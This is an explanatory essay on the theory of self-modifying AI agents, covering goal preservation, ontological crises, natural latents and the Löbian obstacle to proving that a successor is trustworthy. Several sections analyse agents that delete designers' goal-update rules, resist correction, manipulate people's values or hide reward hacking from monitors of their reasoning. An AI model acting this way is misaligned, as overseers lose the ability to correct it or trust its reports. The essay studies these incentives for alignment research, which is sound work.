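An environment that can read an agent's code can also reward the agent for changing itself. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which an agent gains the most by making itself unable to act again except in some default way. A utility maximiser would do so. Suppose another firm promises the car program ten weeks of designs scoring 0.9 if the program disables itself first. The program would get a total of 9 if the firm kept its promise, compared with 6 if the program carried on as before. If it would get nothing from a broken promise, a realistic program should accept when its probability that the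 firm will keep its promise exceeds two thirds (6/9).

This doesn't contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem, because they assume that percepts don't depend on how the agent has modified itself. The same assumption excludes Omohundro's case of deterrence, which works only if the rival can inspect the new goal. The assumption is strong for software that people or other programs can examine.

### An agent that learns its own value

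Realistic evaluation requires an agent to predict what its successor will do. This is difficult if the successor has more computing power, because the agent can't work out in advance what a faster version of itself would calculate. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes that the agent learn from its record instead.

At each step, the agent calculates the discounted sum of the utilities that followed each earlier action. It scales these sums so that short and long stretches of history are comparable. With γ = 0.9, two steps with utilities of 0.5 and 0.7 give 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.13. Dividing by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 gives about 5.9, roughly the discounted sum from a utility of 0.59 at every step forever. The agent treats these scaled values as further observations, and its world model learns to predict them.

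The agent then picks the action with the highest predicted value. If extra memory has usually led to better designs, the agent can predict that more memory will help, without having to simulate the improved version. Hibbard compares this with predicting a chess program's rating from how many moves ahead it searches. The agent doesn't assume what form it will have in future, but its predictions about a radical rewrite would have to come from experience with smaller ones.

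Hibbard applies this design to an agent whose utility comes from a model of human values, which raises a dilemma over which date's values to use. If the agent scores the results of each action by the values people held just before that action, it can keep up with changing values, but it also has a reason to change people so that they are easier to please. If it scores its whole record by people's values at a single date, which its program moves forward from time to time, it gains nothing by changing people. But it then chooses actions that serve the values of the date currently set, and moving the date would make it serve different values, so it may delete the instruction that does this.

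In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. The same incentive protects a goal in Proposition 4, but here it defeats the designers' plan to update the goal.

Hibbard's solution uses the values people held just before each action, and gives a value of 0 to any past action that raised its own score by changing those values. For each later time, the agent compares how people would then rate the results with how people before the action would have rated them. Hibbard offers three possible tests: the strictest forbids any increase at any later time, another forbids an increase on average, and the last forbids an upward trend.

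Suppose the car program runs an advertising campaign. Buyers before the campaign would have rated the resulting cars at 5, and buyers at three later dates rate the same cars at 3, 5 and 6, so the differences are −2, 0 and +1. The campaign fails the strictest test because one difference is positive. It passes the average test because the differences sum to −1. It fails the trend test, which gives later differences more weight, because the weighted sum is 1 × (−2) + 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 1.

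These tests can't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. If the program published accurate crash statistics and buyers came to value its safer cars more, it would also get a 0. Hibbard concedes that penalising past actions prevents similar future ones only if the agent's model generalises correctly, and he expects statistical estimates of the risk rather than a proof.

### Small errors that grow

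The theorems about goal preservation concern agents that always make the best choice. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study agents that are only nearly optimal. Their "ε-optimizer" may fall short of the best possible expected utility by up to ε.

If such an agent can modify itself, then at step t its expected future utility may be below the best achievable by as much as

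min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

The second term is the most utility any agent can lose when each step is worth at most 1. With γ = 0.9, it is 10. If ε is 0.1, the possible loss grows from 0.1 at the first step to about 1 at step 23 and 10 by step 45.

The loss grows because of discounting. A loss of 10 at step 45 counts as less than 0.1 at step 1, so an agent with a 0.1 margin of error might accept a rewrite that works perfectly for 44 steps and then never does anything useful again. An agent that kept its original planner would plan again at step 45 and still come within 0.1 of the best result, but the self-modifying agent no longer has that planner.

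For someone who cares only about discounted utility from the first step, the loss never exceeds 0.1. But designers often include a discount factor to make the calculations manageable, not because they are indifferent to what happens after step 45.

Errors in what the agent knows don't build up in this way. Tětek and colleagues show that, with γ = 0.9, a perfect optimiser whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step loses at most 0.2, however many times it modifies itself. If its predictions are instead off by 0.01, it can lose more, up to about 1.7, but this limit doesn't grow with time either. The agent still makes the best choices by its slightly wrong standard, so it has no reason to choose a successor that is worse by that standard.

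Tětek and colleagues also say that Everitt and colleagues' theorem holds only with probability 1, not in every case. This matters if some percepts have probability zero, because a successor could then behave badly after one of them without lowering expected utility. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by giving every percept a positive probability.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would decay like this. They also leave out any means for people to correct the agent. They suggest studying agents that know they make mistakes, which might be more reluctant to rewrite themselves. Still, their result undermines the assumption that a nearly perfect agent would keep nearly the same goal. All of these theorems also assume an agent with an explicit utility function. A trained neural network may have no such function written in its code, so the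 theorems don't show whether it would protect whatever goals it has.

### Goals that reward is supposed to revise

A realistic agent protects its goal even when its designers want the goal to change. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent will resist correction if its designers specified the first utility function badly. If it is supposed to learn by replacing one utility function with another, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, because trying apparently inferior actions lowers its expected utility.

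This is a problem for the design Gödel machine's requirements. Suppose the car program treats the requirement φ₁, that cars should be frugal, as its goal. It values a frugal car at 8 and a fast one at 2, regardless of what buyers do. Its designers have added a rule that replaces φ₁ with a requirement for speed after three commercial failures in a row. The program has ten cars left to design and expects frugal ones to fail.

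If the program keeps the rule, it will build three frugal cars and seven fast ones, worth 3 × 8 + 7 × 2 = 38 by its current requirement. If it deletes the rule, it will build ten frugal cars, worth 80. A realistic program therefore deletes the rule, even though it correctly predicts that nobody will buy the cars.

The other kinds of agent are no safer. An ignorant program predicts that it will keep building frugal cars with or without the rule, so it scores both options at 80 and has no reason to protect the rule from damage. A hedonistic program would let its requirement change, but it would score highest by adopting one that every car satisfies.

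If the program treats φ₁ as a guess about an unknown goal, it has a reason to keep the rule, because without it the program could not learn from failed sales and would expect less reward. This matches Hibbard's distinction between beliefs, which an agent revises from past experience, and utility, which it protects when it considers future actions. Hein and Condat's requirements are expectations about reward, so they belong with the beliefs. Their meta-utility function would have to judge a change to a requirement by expected reward, not by how well the machine's designs satisfy the current requirement.

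Even if its requirements can be revised, the program would still protect the rest of its goal, including its commitment to buyers' rewards and the rule for interpreting them. If its designers later decided that it should also count the pollution its cars cause, it would have the same reason to resist as the chess robot faced with checkers.

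## What happens to the utility function when the agent's concepts change?

An agent can keep its utility function unchanged and still lose its goal, because the function refers to things in the agent's model of the world, and a better model may not contain them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms, and the old rule for calculating temperature would then have no inputs.

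AIXI avoids this problem because its utility depends only on its inputs, and the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent may manipulate its inputs, and Hibbard rejects it for much the same reason.

### Translating new states into old ones

De Blanc keeps the original utility function and looks for a map, φ, from the states of the agent's new model to those of its old one. Since a new state may correspond to several old ones, φ gives a probability for each old state. The agent then scores the new state by its expected utility under the original function.

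The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the model to another state with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. Both models have the same actions and observations. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on this structure, not on the states' names. If the two models are nearly identical in structure, φ should match their states nearly one to one.

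To find φ, he adds a second map that goes from the old model to the new one, and he chooses the pair of maps that best lets each model simulate the other. The quantity he minimises is the sum of four kinds of error:

- the error in predicting what each action does in the new model by translating the state into the old model, taking the action there and translating the result back
- the error in predicting what each action does in the old model by going through the new one
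- the error in predicting the new model's observations from the old model's
- the error in predicting the old model's observations from the new model's

He measures each error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise from expecting one set of probabilities when another is correct. It is 0 if the two sets are the same, and it grows as the prediction gives less probability to what actually happens. (The printed formula has an extra map in both observation terms, apparently by mistake, since the sizes of the matrices wouldn't fit.)

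This quantity doesn't include utility, so an agent that follows the method can't choose a translation just because it makes the agent's situation look good, the way the design Gödel machine could choose a convenient requirement.

### A corridor with an extra position

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so position 4 has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

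De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

| New position | Translation into the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Position 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Position 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | Position 2 with probability 0.503, position 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
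| 4 | Position 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | Position 4 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc thinks one could just barely defend stopping a step short, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

The outcome for other goals also depends heavily on the map. If the goal had been old position 3, which was third from the left and second from the right, new position 4 would have utility 1 and the middle about 0.5, so the agent would count from the right. If the goal had been old position 2, the agent would count from the left. In both cases it counts from the nearer end, which is sensible, though nobody chose that rule.

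The two models can't simulate each other perfectly. If the agent moves right from new position 2, it arrives at new position 3. To predict this through the old model, it translates its position to old position 2, moves right to old position 3 and translates back. The second map sends old position 3 to new position 4 with probability 0.715 and to new position 3, the correct answer, with probability only 0.283, which adds −ln 0.283 ≈ 1.26 to the total error. When a position is translated into the other model and back, each old position returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85, but the new middle position does so with a probability of only 0.276. De Blanc's statement that this round trip nearly recovers the position is therefore true for the old positions but not for the new middle one.

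De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only small finite models, because the computation becomes intractable for large ones. Hill climbing also found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves, although a better one may exist elsewhere. De Blanc leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, or if the new model is continuous.

A good map may not exist even if two models make exactly the same predictions. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies models much like de Blanc's and proves that, for some simple patterns of behaviour, there is no single model that all the models producing the pattern map onto, even approximately. Cifuentes's maps send each state to a single state, whereas de Blanc's can split a state between several, so the result doesn't show that de Blanc's method fails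 in such cases. It is still a reason for caution, because hill climbing always returns some map, however bad.

Cifuentes has a more positive result for models whose hidden state contains no information about the future beyond what the history of actions and observations gives. If two such models make similar enough predictions after every possible history, the simplest version of one maps onto the simplest version of the other with a small error. The condition includes rare histories because two models of a car might differ only in what happens after a one-in-a-million battery fault. Their overall predictions are almost identical, but the state "after the fault" in one may have no counterpart in the other.

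### The diamond maximiser

In the corridor example, the designers could at least identify the old state they cared about. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about AI alignment, considers an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the designers may still lack two kinds of knowledge.

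An agent's designers may not know what the world is made of. To specify diamond, they could define a carbon atom by its six protons and a proton by its quarks, but quarks may consist of something undiscovered. The designers may also not know where the agent's model represents diamond. Hibbard's agent faced this second problem when it had to find "John Smith" in a learned model. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, designers with a complete theory of physics could still be unable to read the program their agent uses to predict its camera's input.

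Fixing the representation can fail to solve the second problem. Arbital describes designers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. They allow the agent to consider only universes made of classical atoms, and they write a utility function that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that the world is quantum-mechanical. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer in a world of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent sees. The agent therefore tries to make diamonds outside this computer. It places no value on the diamonds that people would recognise, because it considers them only part of the simulation.

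The article points out that a practical agent would run into trouble long before it revised the laws of physics. It would think about wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry rather than model an aeroplane atom by atom, and it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds well before its physics changed.

Even a successful translation can leave part of the goal undecided. Once the agent knows about nuclei, it can translate "carbon" as "a nucleus with six protons". Carbon-14 fits this definition and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons. Whether it should count as carbon depends on what the designers wanted, and they had never thought about it. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people can't answer just by learning more about chimpanzee brains.

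Concepts can merge as well as split. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions the Greek astronomers who had separate names for the morning star and the evening star before they recognised that both were Venus. If an agent valued a visit to the morning star at 10 and a visit to the evening star at 0, a map that weights the two old concepts equally would value a visit to Venus at 5, which may not be what anyone wanted.

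### Proposed answers

Arbital suggests limiting the agent to models, such as networks of causes and effects, in which its designers can find things. The designers could then define "diamond" as whatever causes certain pictures of diamonds. However, the agent's best network might mainly simulate some other program, with the diamonds hidden inside that program.

The agent could also ask its programmers what they meant, but it has to find them first, and if its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, it has the same problem again. A critic who commented on Arbital's article replies that whatever method first taught the agent what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics. The critic thinks the diamond example makes the problem look stranger than it is by tempting people to write a model of the world by hand. This is a good reply to the problem of finding the programmers,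 but it helps less with carbon-14, because relearning "carbon" from the old examples won't settle a case that those examples never included.

In the philosophy master's thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that a change in concepts can raise several problems, which differ greatly in difficulty. In the easiest cases, a bridge law connects the old concept to the new one, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. Sometimes one concept corresponds to many lower-level arrangements, as pain does to different patterns of brain activity, and no single law covers them all. In the hardest cases, such as the change from Newton's concept of mass to Einstein's, the two theories may have no logical connection, and the agent would need to understand both. An agent's model can also come to cover more of the world without becoming more detailed.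 For example, an agent that drives people to work might learn about the rest of the universe and conclude that one commute makes no difference to anything.

For cases of the last kind, Pärnpuu proposes that the agent simulate both the old and the new model and keep the one under which it succeeds more often. Pärnpuu acknowledges that the measure of success must not depend on the change. If it does, the agent will keep whichever interpretation is easiest to satisfy. The thesis also reproduces Armstrong's ranking of what could happen to a utility function in such a crisis. In this ranking, an agent that finds the world incomprehensible poses no danger, while the greatest danger comes from a function that has picked up a lot of noise, because people would struggle to detect the change.

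An agent might instead treat a change of concepts like any other action. *What's a good ontology?* proposes that the agent use its present concepts to predict the results of the change and its present values to score them. A realistic agent tests a new utility function the same way, and this test would stop it from casually dropping "diamond" from its vocabulary. The test also makes the agent conservative. As the essay observes, someone who has never heard of other planets can't want to explore them, so present values may assign no value to things the agent could want only after gaining a new concept. An agent that judges a rival model by its present one will also tend to favour the present one, which is why Hibbard wanted beliefs to depend on how well they explain the past.

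### Natural latents

Some concepts may survive a change of model without any special procedure. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables, meaning quantities that neither agent observes directly. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses. They prove that this holds exactly when hers meets two conditions:

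- Mediation: once Alice knows the value of her variable, X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: she can work out the value of her variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. A car's fuel consumption is nearly a natural latent for two long test drives. Either drive alone gives nearly the same estimate of it, and once the program knows the car's fuel consumption, knowing how much petrol one drive used barely helps it predict how much the other used. Wentworth and Lorell's examples include the temperature of a gas, which an observer can measure in any of several well-separated regions.

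The theorem assumes that Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, so it accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's variable can be calculated from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, and Alice's variable is a function of his in both cases only if she can calculate it from each of them.

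The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the majority in the first, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the majority.

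If Alice is the car program before a rewrite and Bob is the program afterwards, a goal that refers to natural latents will still have something to refer to. But the theorem guarantees this only for observations on which the two programs agree, and a program usually adopts a new model because the new model predicts something differently. Many pairs of observations also have no natural latent. The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

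### Whether different learners form matching concepts

If separate learners tended to form the same concepts, an agent's old and new models would probably share most of theirs. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Their evidence was that larger networks represent the same items more similarly, even when one network processes images and the other text.

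*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of this similarity between networks came from the way researchers measured it. A wider network represents each item with more numbers, which raises certain similarity scores even between unrelated networks. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the items, so that a picture of a car might be paired with the caption for a horse, and counted only similarity above the level the shuffled items produced. The trend towards overall similarity then largely disappeared. Networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

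*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that this comparison mixed up two differences, because the measure for neighbours ignored distances while the measures for the whole collection depended on them. The paper compared networks by their minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. The trees of more capable networks increasingly matched in which items they linked across the whole collection, but the lengths of the links matched much less closely.

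This suggests that a term like "a car of this sort" in a utility function may carry over to a new model better than one like "no more than this much". A threshold that is right in one representation could be too strict or too lenient in another. The evidence is indirect because these studies compared separately trained networks rather than one agent before and after a rewrite.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures don't by themselves determine what a representation is about. If two networks both have a feature that responds to petrol cars with low consumption and to all electric cars, that feature could stand for "frugal" or for "frugal or electric", and the match between the networks won't show which. More varied experience can help. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that a learner can recover hidden concepts if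 the classes of things it observes differ from one another in enough ways. A program that has seen only petrol cars has little chance of separating concepts that always vary together in them.

### Scoring a representation changes it

So far, the representation has changed because the agent learned something. It can also change because the utility function refers to it. Suppose that training adjusts the car program's internal estimate x of a car's fuel use, and that the car really uses 5 litres per 100 kilometres. Training penalises the squared error of the estimate, and it also adds a penalty of 2 per estimated litre to discourage thirsty designs. The total is

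(x − 5)² + 2x

which is lowest at x = 4. The estimate falls by a litre, and the car still uses 5. If the program needs the true figure for something else, such as predicting how far the car can travel, training may store it in another part of the network where the penalty doesn't apply. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a similar result from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, about a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly, became 61% less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

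Designers can reduce the problem by training the estimate only on how well it predicts and using the score only to choose between designs. This separation is harder to maintain in a program that rewrites itself. If the program tries several new design languages and keeps the one in which its cars score best, it will tend to keep a language that understates fuel use, even if no estimate was trained on the score. De Blanc's method is partly protected because its measure of error doesn't depend on utility. But if the search ends in several local optima, an agent that chose among the resulting maps by utility would lose that protection.

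### "Uses little fuel" after a rewrite for electric cars

Suppose the car program's requirement is "uses little fuel", which it has always checked as a limit of 3 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres. It then rewrites its design rules to admit electric cars. A litre of petrol contains about 9 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy. Suppose it costs 2 units of money, and a kilowatt-hour at a public charger costs 0.5. The old limit could then mean any of three things:

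| Meaning of the requirement | Limit per 100 km | Small electric car (15 kWh per 100 km) | Heavy electric car (30 kWh per 100 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little petrol | 3 litres | Passes with 0 | Passes with 0 |
| Little energy | 27 kWh | Passes with 15 | Fails with 30 |
| Low running cost | 6 units | Fails with 7.5 | Fails with 15 |

For petrol cars at a fixed price, the three limits are equivalent, so the program's past designs contain no evidence about which one was meant.

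The proposals above don't settle the matter either. Petrol consumption may be a natural latent for two test drives, and it is unchanged by the rewrite. But electric cars use no petrol on either drive, so they all pass, however much energy they waste. A bridge law that equates a litre of petrol with 9 kilowatt-hours gives a sensible limit, but only someone who already thinks the requirement is meant to limit energy use would adopt that law.

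De Blanc's map would translate an electric car into the petrol cars that behave most like it, and which cars those are would depend on what the program observes. An electric car resembles a petrol car that uses very little fuel if the program reads fuel gauges, but a heavy electric car resembles one that uses a lot if the program reads drivers' bills. The method also requires both models to have the same actions, and the new language may contain actions that the old one lacked, such as "add a battery".

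The question is easier if the requirement is only a forecast of what buyers will reward, as in Hein and Condat's preferred interpretation, because the program can then treat the three meanings as hypotheses. Suppose it considers them equally likely, and a car earns a reward with probability 0.8 if it meets buyers' actual requirement and 0.2 if it doesn't. If the small electric car earns nothing, the probability of "low running cost" rises from 1/3 to 2/3, because that is the only meaning under which the car fails. If it earns a reward, the probability falls to 1/9, and the program can try the heavy car to distinguish the other two meanings. This works because the reward is an input whose meaning didn't change when the program rewrote its design language.

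Using payment this way makes the program vulnerable again to tampering with its inputs. It also doesn't help if the designers wanted low fuel use for its own sake. If they wanted to limit pollution and buyers don't care about pollution, the program can't learn that aim from sales. None of the three meanings in the table would be right, because an electric car's pollution depends partly on how power stations generate its electricity, and the program's old language had no word for a power station.

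## Can a machine prove that its rewritten self will do better?

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that switching now yields more utility than carrying on, a statement called the target theorem. The proof is hardest when the new version will also act on proofs. The machine then has to show that its successor's proofs will lead to good decisions, although it doesn't yet know what the successor will prove. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to proving this.

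### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Numbers can encode strings of symbols, so T can express statements about its own proofs. For any statement S, one of these is "if T proves S, then S is true". Anyone who trusts T will accept this for every S, but by Löb's theorem, T can prove it only when it can also prove S.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

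1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add "S is false" to T as an extra axiom, and call the larger system T*. In T*, S is false, so it follows that T doesn't prove S.
3. T* is inconsistent exactly when T proves S. "T doesn't prove S" therefore amounts to "T* is consistent", and T* has just proved it.
4. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So T* is inconsistent, which means that T proves S.

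If S is "0 = 1", the statement in the first step amounts to "T is consistent", which T can prove only if it also proves 0 = 1.

This is a problem for an agent that wants to rely on proofs it hasn't seen, but not for someone who already has a proof of S.

### Approving a successor

AIXI plans on the assumption that its future versions will go on maximising expected utility, so it never has to ask whether they will. Orseau and Ring dropped this assumption in 2012 in their model of space-time embedded intelligence, where the agent is a program on a computer that is itself part of the world. At each step, the environment determines which program runs next, with probabilities that depend on the programs so far. A deliberate rewrite and a technician's edit are therefore the same kind of event. The best program to start with is the π, among those short enough for the computer, that maximises

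E[ γ₁u₁ + γ₂u₂ + γ₃u₃ + … | π₁ = π ]

where π₁ is the first program, u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities at each step, and the discount weights γ₁, γ₂ and so on have a finite sum.

In this model, the agent has to predict its successors' behavior as it would anything else in its environment. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines whether it could do so by proof. The paper simplifies the model to an agent that makes one observation and takes one action, which may install a successor. The agent has a safe fallback action and a clever component, the suggester, that it doesn't fully trust. The suggester can propose another action, but the agent takes it only if the suggester supplies a valid proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.

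Suppose the car program works this way, and its fallback is to build last year's car again. Anyone who believes what T proves can see that the program will never do worse than last year's car. Now the suggester proposes installing a successor that has the same fallback and will also act on proofs in T. The program might try to approve it as follows:

1. The successor will build either last year's car or a car that T proves to be at least as good.
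2. If it builds last year's car, it does no worse than the fallback.
3. If it builds another car, T proves that this car is at least as good.
4. Therefore this car is at least as good.

The program can establish the first three steps by inspecting the successor's code. For the fourth, it needs to prove in T, for every car the successor might choose, that "if T proves that this car is at least as good as last year's, then it is". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves that every one of those cars is at least as good as last year's, so last year's car would have to be the worst possible choice. Normally it isn't, so the argument fails at this step and the program can't approve a successor that reasons just as it does, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

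If the program could predict the successor's decisions, it could check each chosen car itself and avoid the obstacle. But there is little point in building a successor whose every decision the program can already work out. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses this as the Vingean principle, under which a useful theory of trust between agents must allow for a successor whose choices the first agent can't predict. Limited memory and time don't remove the obstacle either, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for bounded reasoners.

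### Trusting too much

Adding the missing trust as an axiom does not work. Designers can write a system T that contains the axiom "whatever T proves is true", but T then proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and proves every statement, including false ones about which design is best.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a similar failure, which they call the procrastination paradox, that doesn't depend on the details of formal logic. An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it leaves the button alone now, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can safely do nothing now. The agent reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

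An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't complete this reasoning, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle thus blocks a disastrous inference along with many harmless ones, and a remedy has to allow only the harmless ones. Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it suffers from almost the same paradox.

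### Tiling agents and weaker successors

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces Yudkowsky's work with Marcello Herreshoff on agents that will approve building very similar agents with similar goals. They call these "tiling" agents because the same pattern repeats from one generation to the next.

Their simplest remedy is a sequence of systems. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can complete the fourth step of the argument for a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the axiom that whatever T₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

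Starting with a theory higher in the sequence only delays the last rewrite. The agent can also prove less after each rewrite, since T₇ can prove that T₆ is consistent and T₆ can't. It would therefore get steadily worse at judging its successors, even if it became faster at everything else.

In 2013, Fallenstein found an infinite series of systems in which each system can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only theorems of the form "some checkable property holds at every time step t". An example of such a property is "up to step t, the AI has not destroyed the world". An agent can then justify any number of rewrites if it can state its target theorem in this form.

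Fallenstein and Soares compare a rewritten program with a fallback using discounted utility. Suppose the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each step's utility is between 0 and 1. The agent adds the new program's weighted utility over the first few steps to the most it could get afterwards, then compares the sum with the fallback's weighted utility over the same first few steps. For example, suppose a bad rewrite would get 0.5 per step and the fallback would get 0.6. Using the first four steps, the rewrite's sum is about 0.53 and the fallback's is about 0.56, so the rewrite is worse even if it gets the maximum utility from then on.

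| Steps checked | New program so far | Most it could still add | Sum | Fallback so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.125 | 0.563 | 0.525 | Passes |
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.063 | 0.531 | 0.563 | Fails |

Any rewrite that is worse fails a check after some finite number of steps. "The new program is at least as good" is therefore equivalent to "the new program passes every check", and each check is a finite calculation. The method requires an environment that a program can compute exactly, and Fallenstein and Soares only outline the proof. Still, it shows that a fixed limit on the number of rewrites, such as the ladder's limit of seven, is avoidable.

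### Does the obstacle apply to the Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine can't prove that switching to a new program now is strictly better than carrying on. They treat the machine as an agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine, which causes two problems. The machine can't prove that a successor using the same axioms is trustworthy. It also can't prove an upper limit on how well its fallback would do, because it can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. An inconsistent machine can prove anything, so it might happen to "prove" that it should adopt the best possible program, and then adopt it.

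Schmidhuber would probably reply with the Global Optimality Theorem. A proof of the target theorem already takes every later rewrite into account, so the machine needs no separate proof that it can trust its successors. This is correct for any rewrite the machine has proved useful, but Löb's theorem concerns whether the machine can find such a proof. The Global Optimality Theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber can assume this when reasoning about the machine from outside, but the machine can't prove it from those axioms. If the designers add consistency as an axiom, they get a stronger system that can't prove its own consistency either. Both results can hold for a machine that avoids all bad rewrites but rarely improves itself.

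Fallenstein and Soares go too far, however, when they conclude that the machine can't prove any action better than its fallback. In the earlier example with 1,000 cycles left, the axioms implied that no program could earn more than 1 reward per 10 cycles. That cap applies even to an inconsistent machine that gets lucky. The rewrite also gave up proof search, so its behaviour was easy to calculate. The machine could therefore prove that it should switch without trusting any future proof.

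The obstacle affects rewrites that keep the proof searcher, the kind Schmidhuber expects in most environments. Even doubling the searcher's speed is hard to justify, because finding the same rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good, and the machine has no general proof that they will be.

### Trusting future beliefs

Schmidhuber mentions a version of the machine whose theorems are only probably true, because real hardware makes errors. Probabilistic reasoning may also help with self-trust, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for it. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with noticing this in 2013.

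The most developed theory of this kind is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted, and revises them as it calculates. These probabilities act as prices for bets that pay 1 if the statement is true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss.

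One consequence is a form of self-trust. Suppose the car program is estimating whether a design will pass a simulated crash that takes a week to run. Its current probability is 0.6. By tomorrow, partial results will move this to either 0.9 or 0.3, and the program considers the two equally likely, so its expected probability tomorrow is also 0.6. Conditional on tomorrow's figure being 0.9, its present probability should also be about 0.9. Löb's theorem prevents the program from accepting "if I prove it, it is true" in general, but the program can accept "if I become 90% confident, it is about 90% likely".

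A logical inductor meets this standard only approximately and in the long run. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, and it needs far too much computation for practical use. It also lets an agent trust its future beliefs, but not its future decisions. Demski and colleagues say that logical induction lacks some of what a theory of decisions needs, and that earlier attempts to fill the gap did not produce a tiling theorem.

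Their own results concern agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the chance. They use updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. In their main theorem, each self-modification fixes one future response in advance, and the agent never strictly prefers to make such a modification.

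The proof compares committing now to a car for next month with leaving the choice until then. Committing now is worth no more than acting normally today and building the best car next month. If the program also expects its later choice to be as good as the best car, it gains nothing by committing now.

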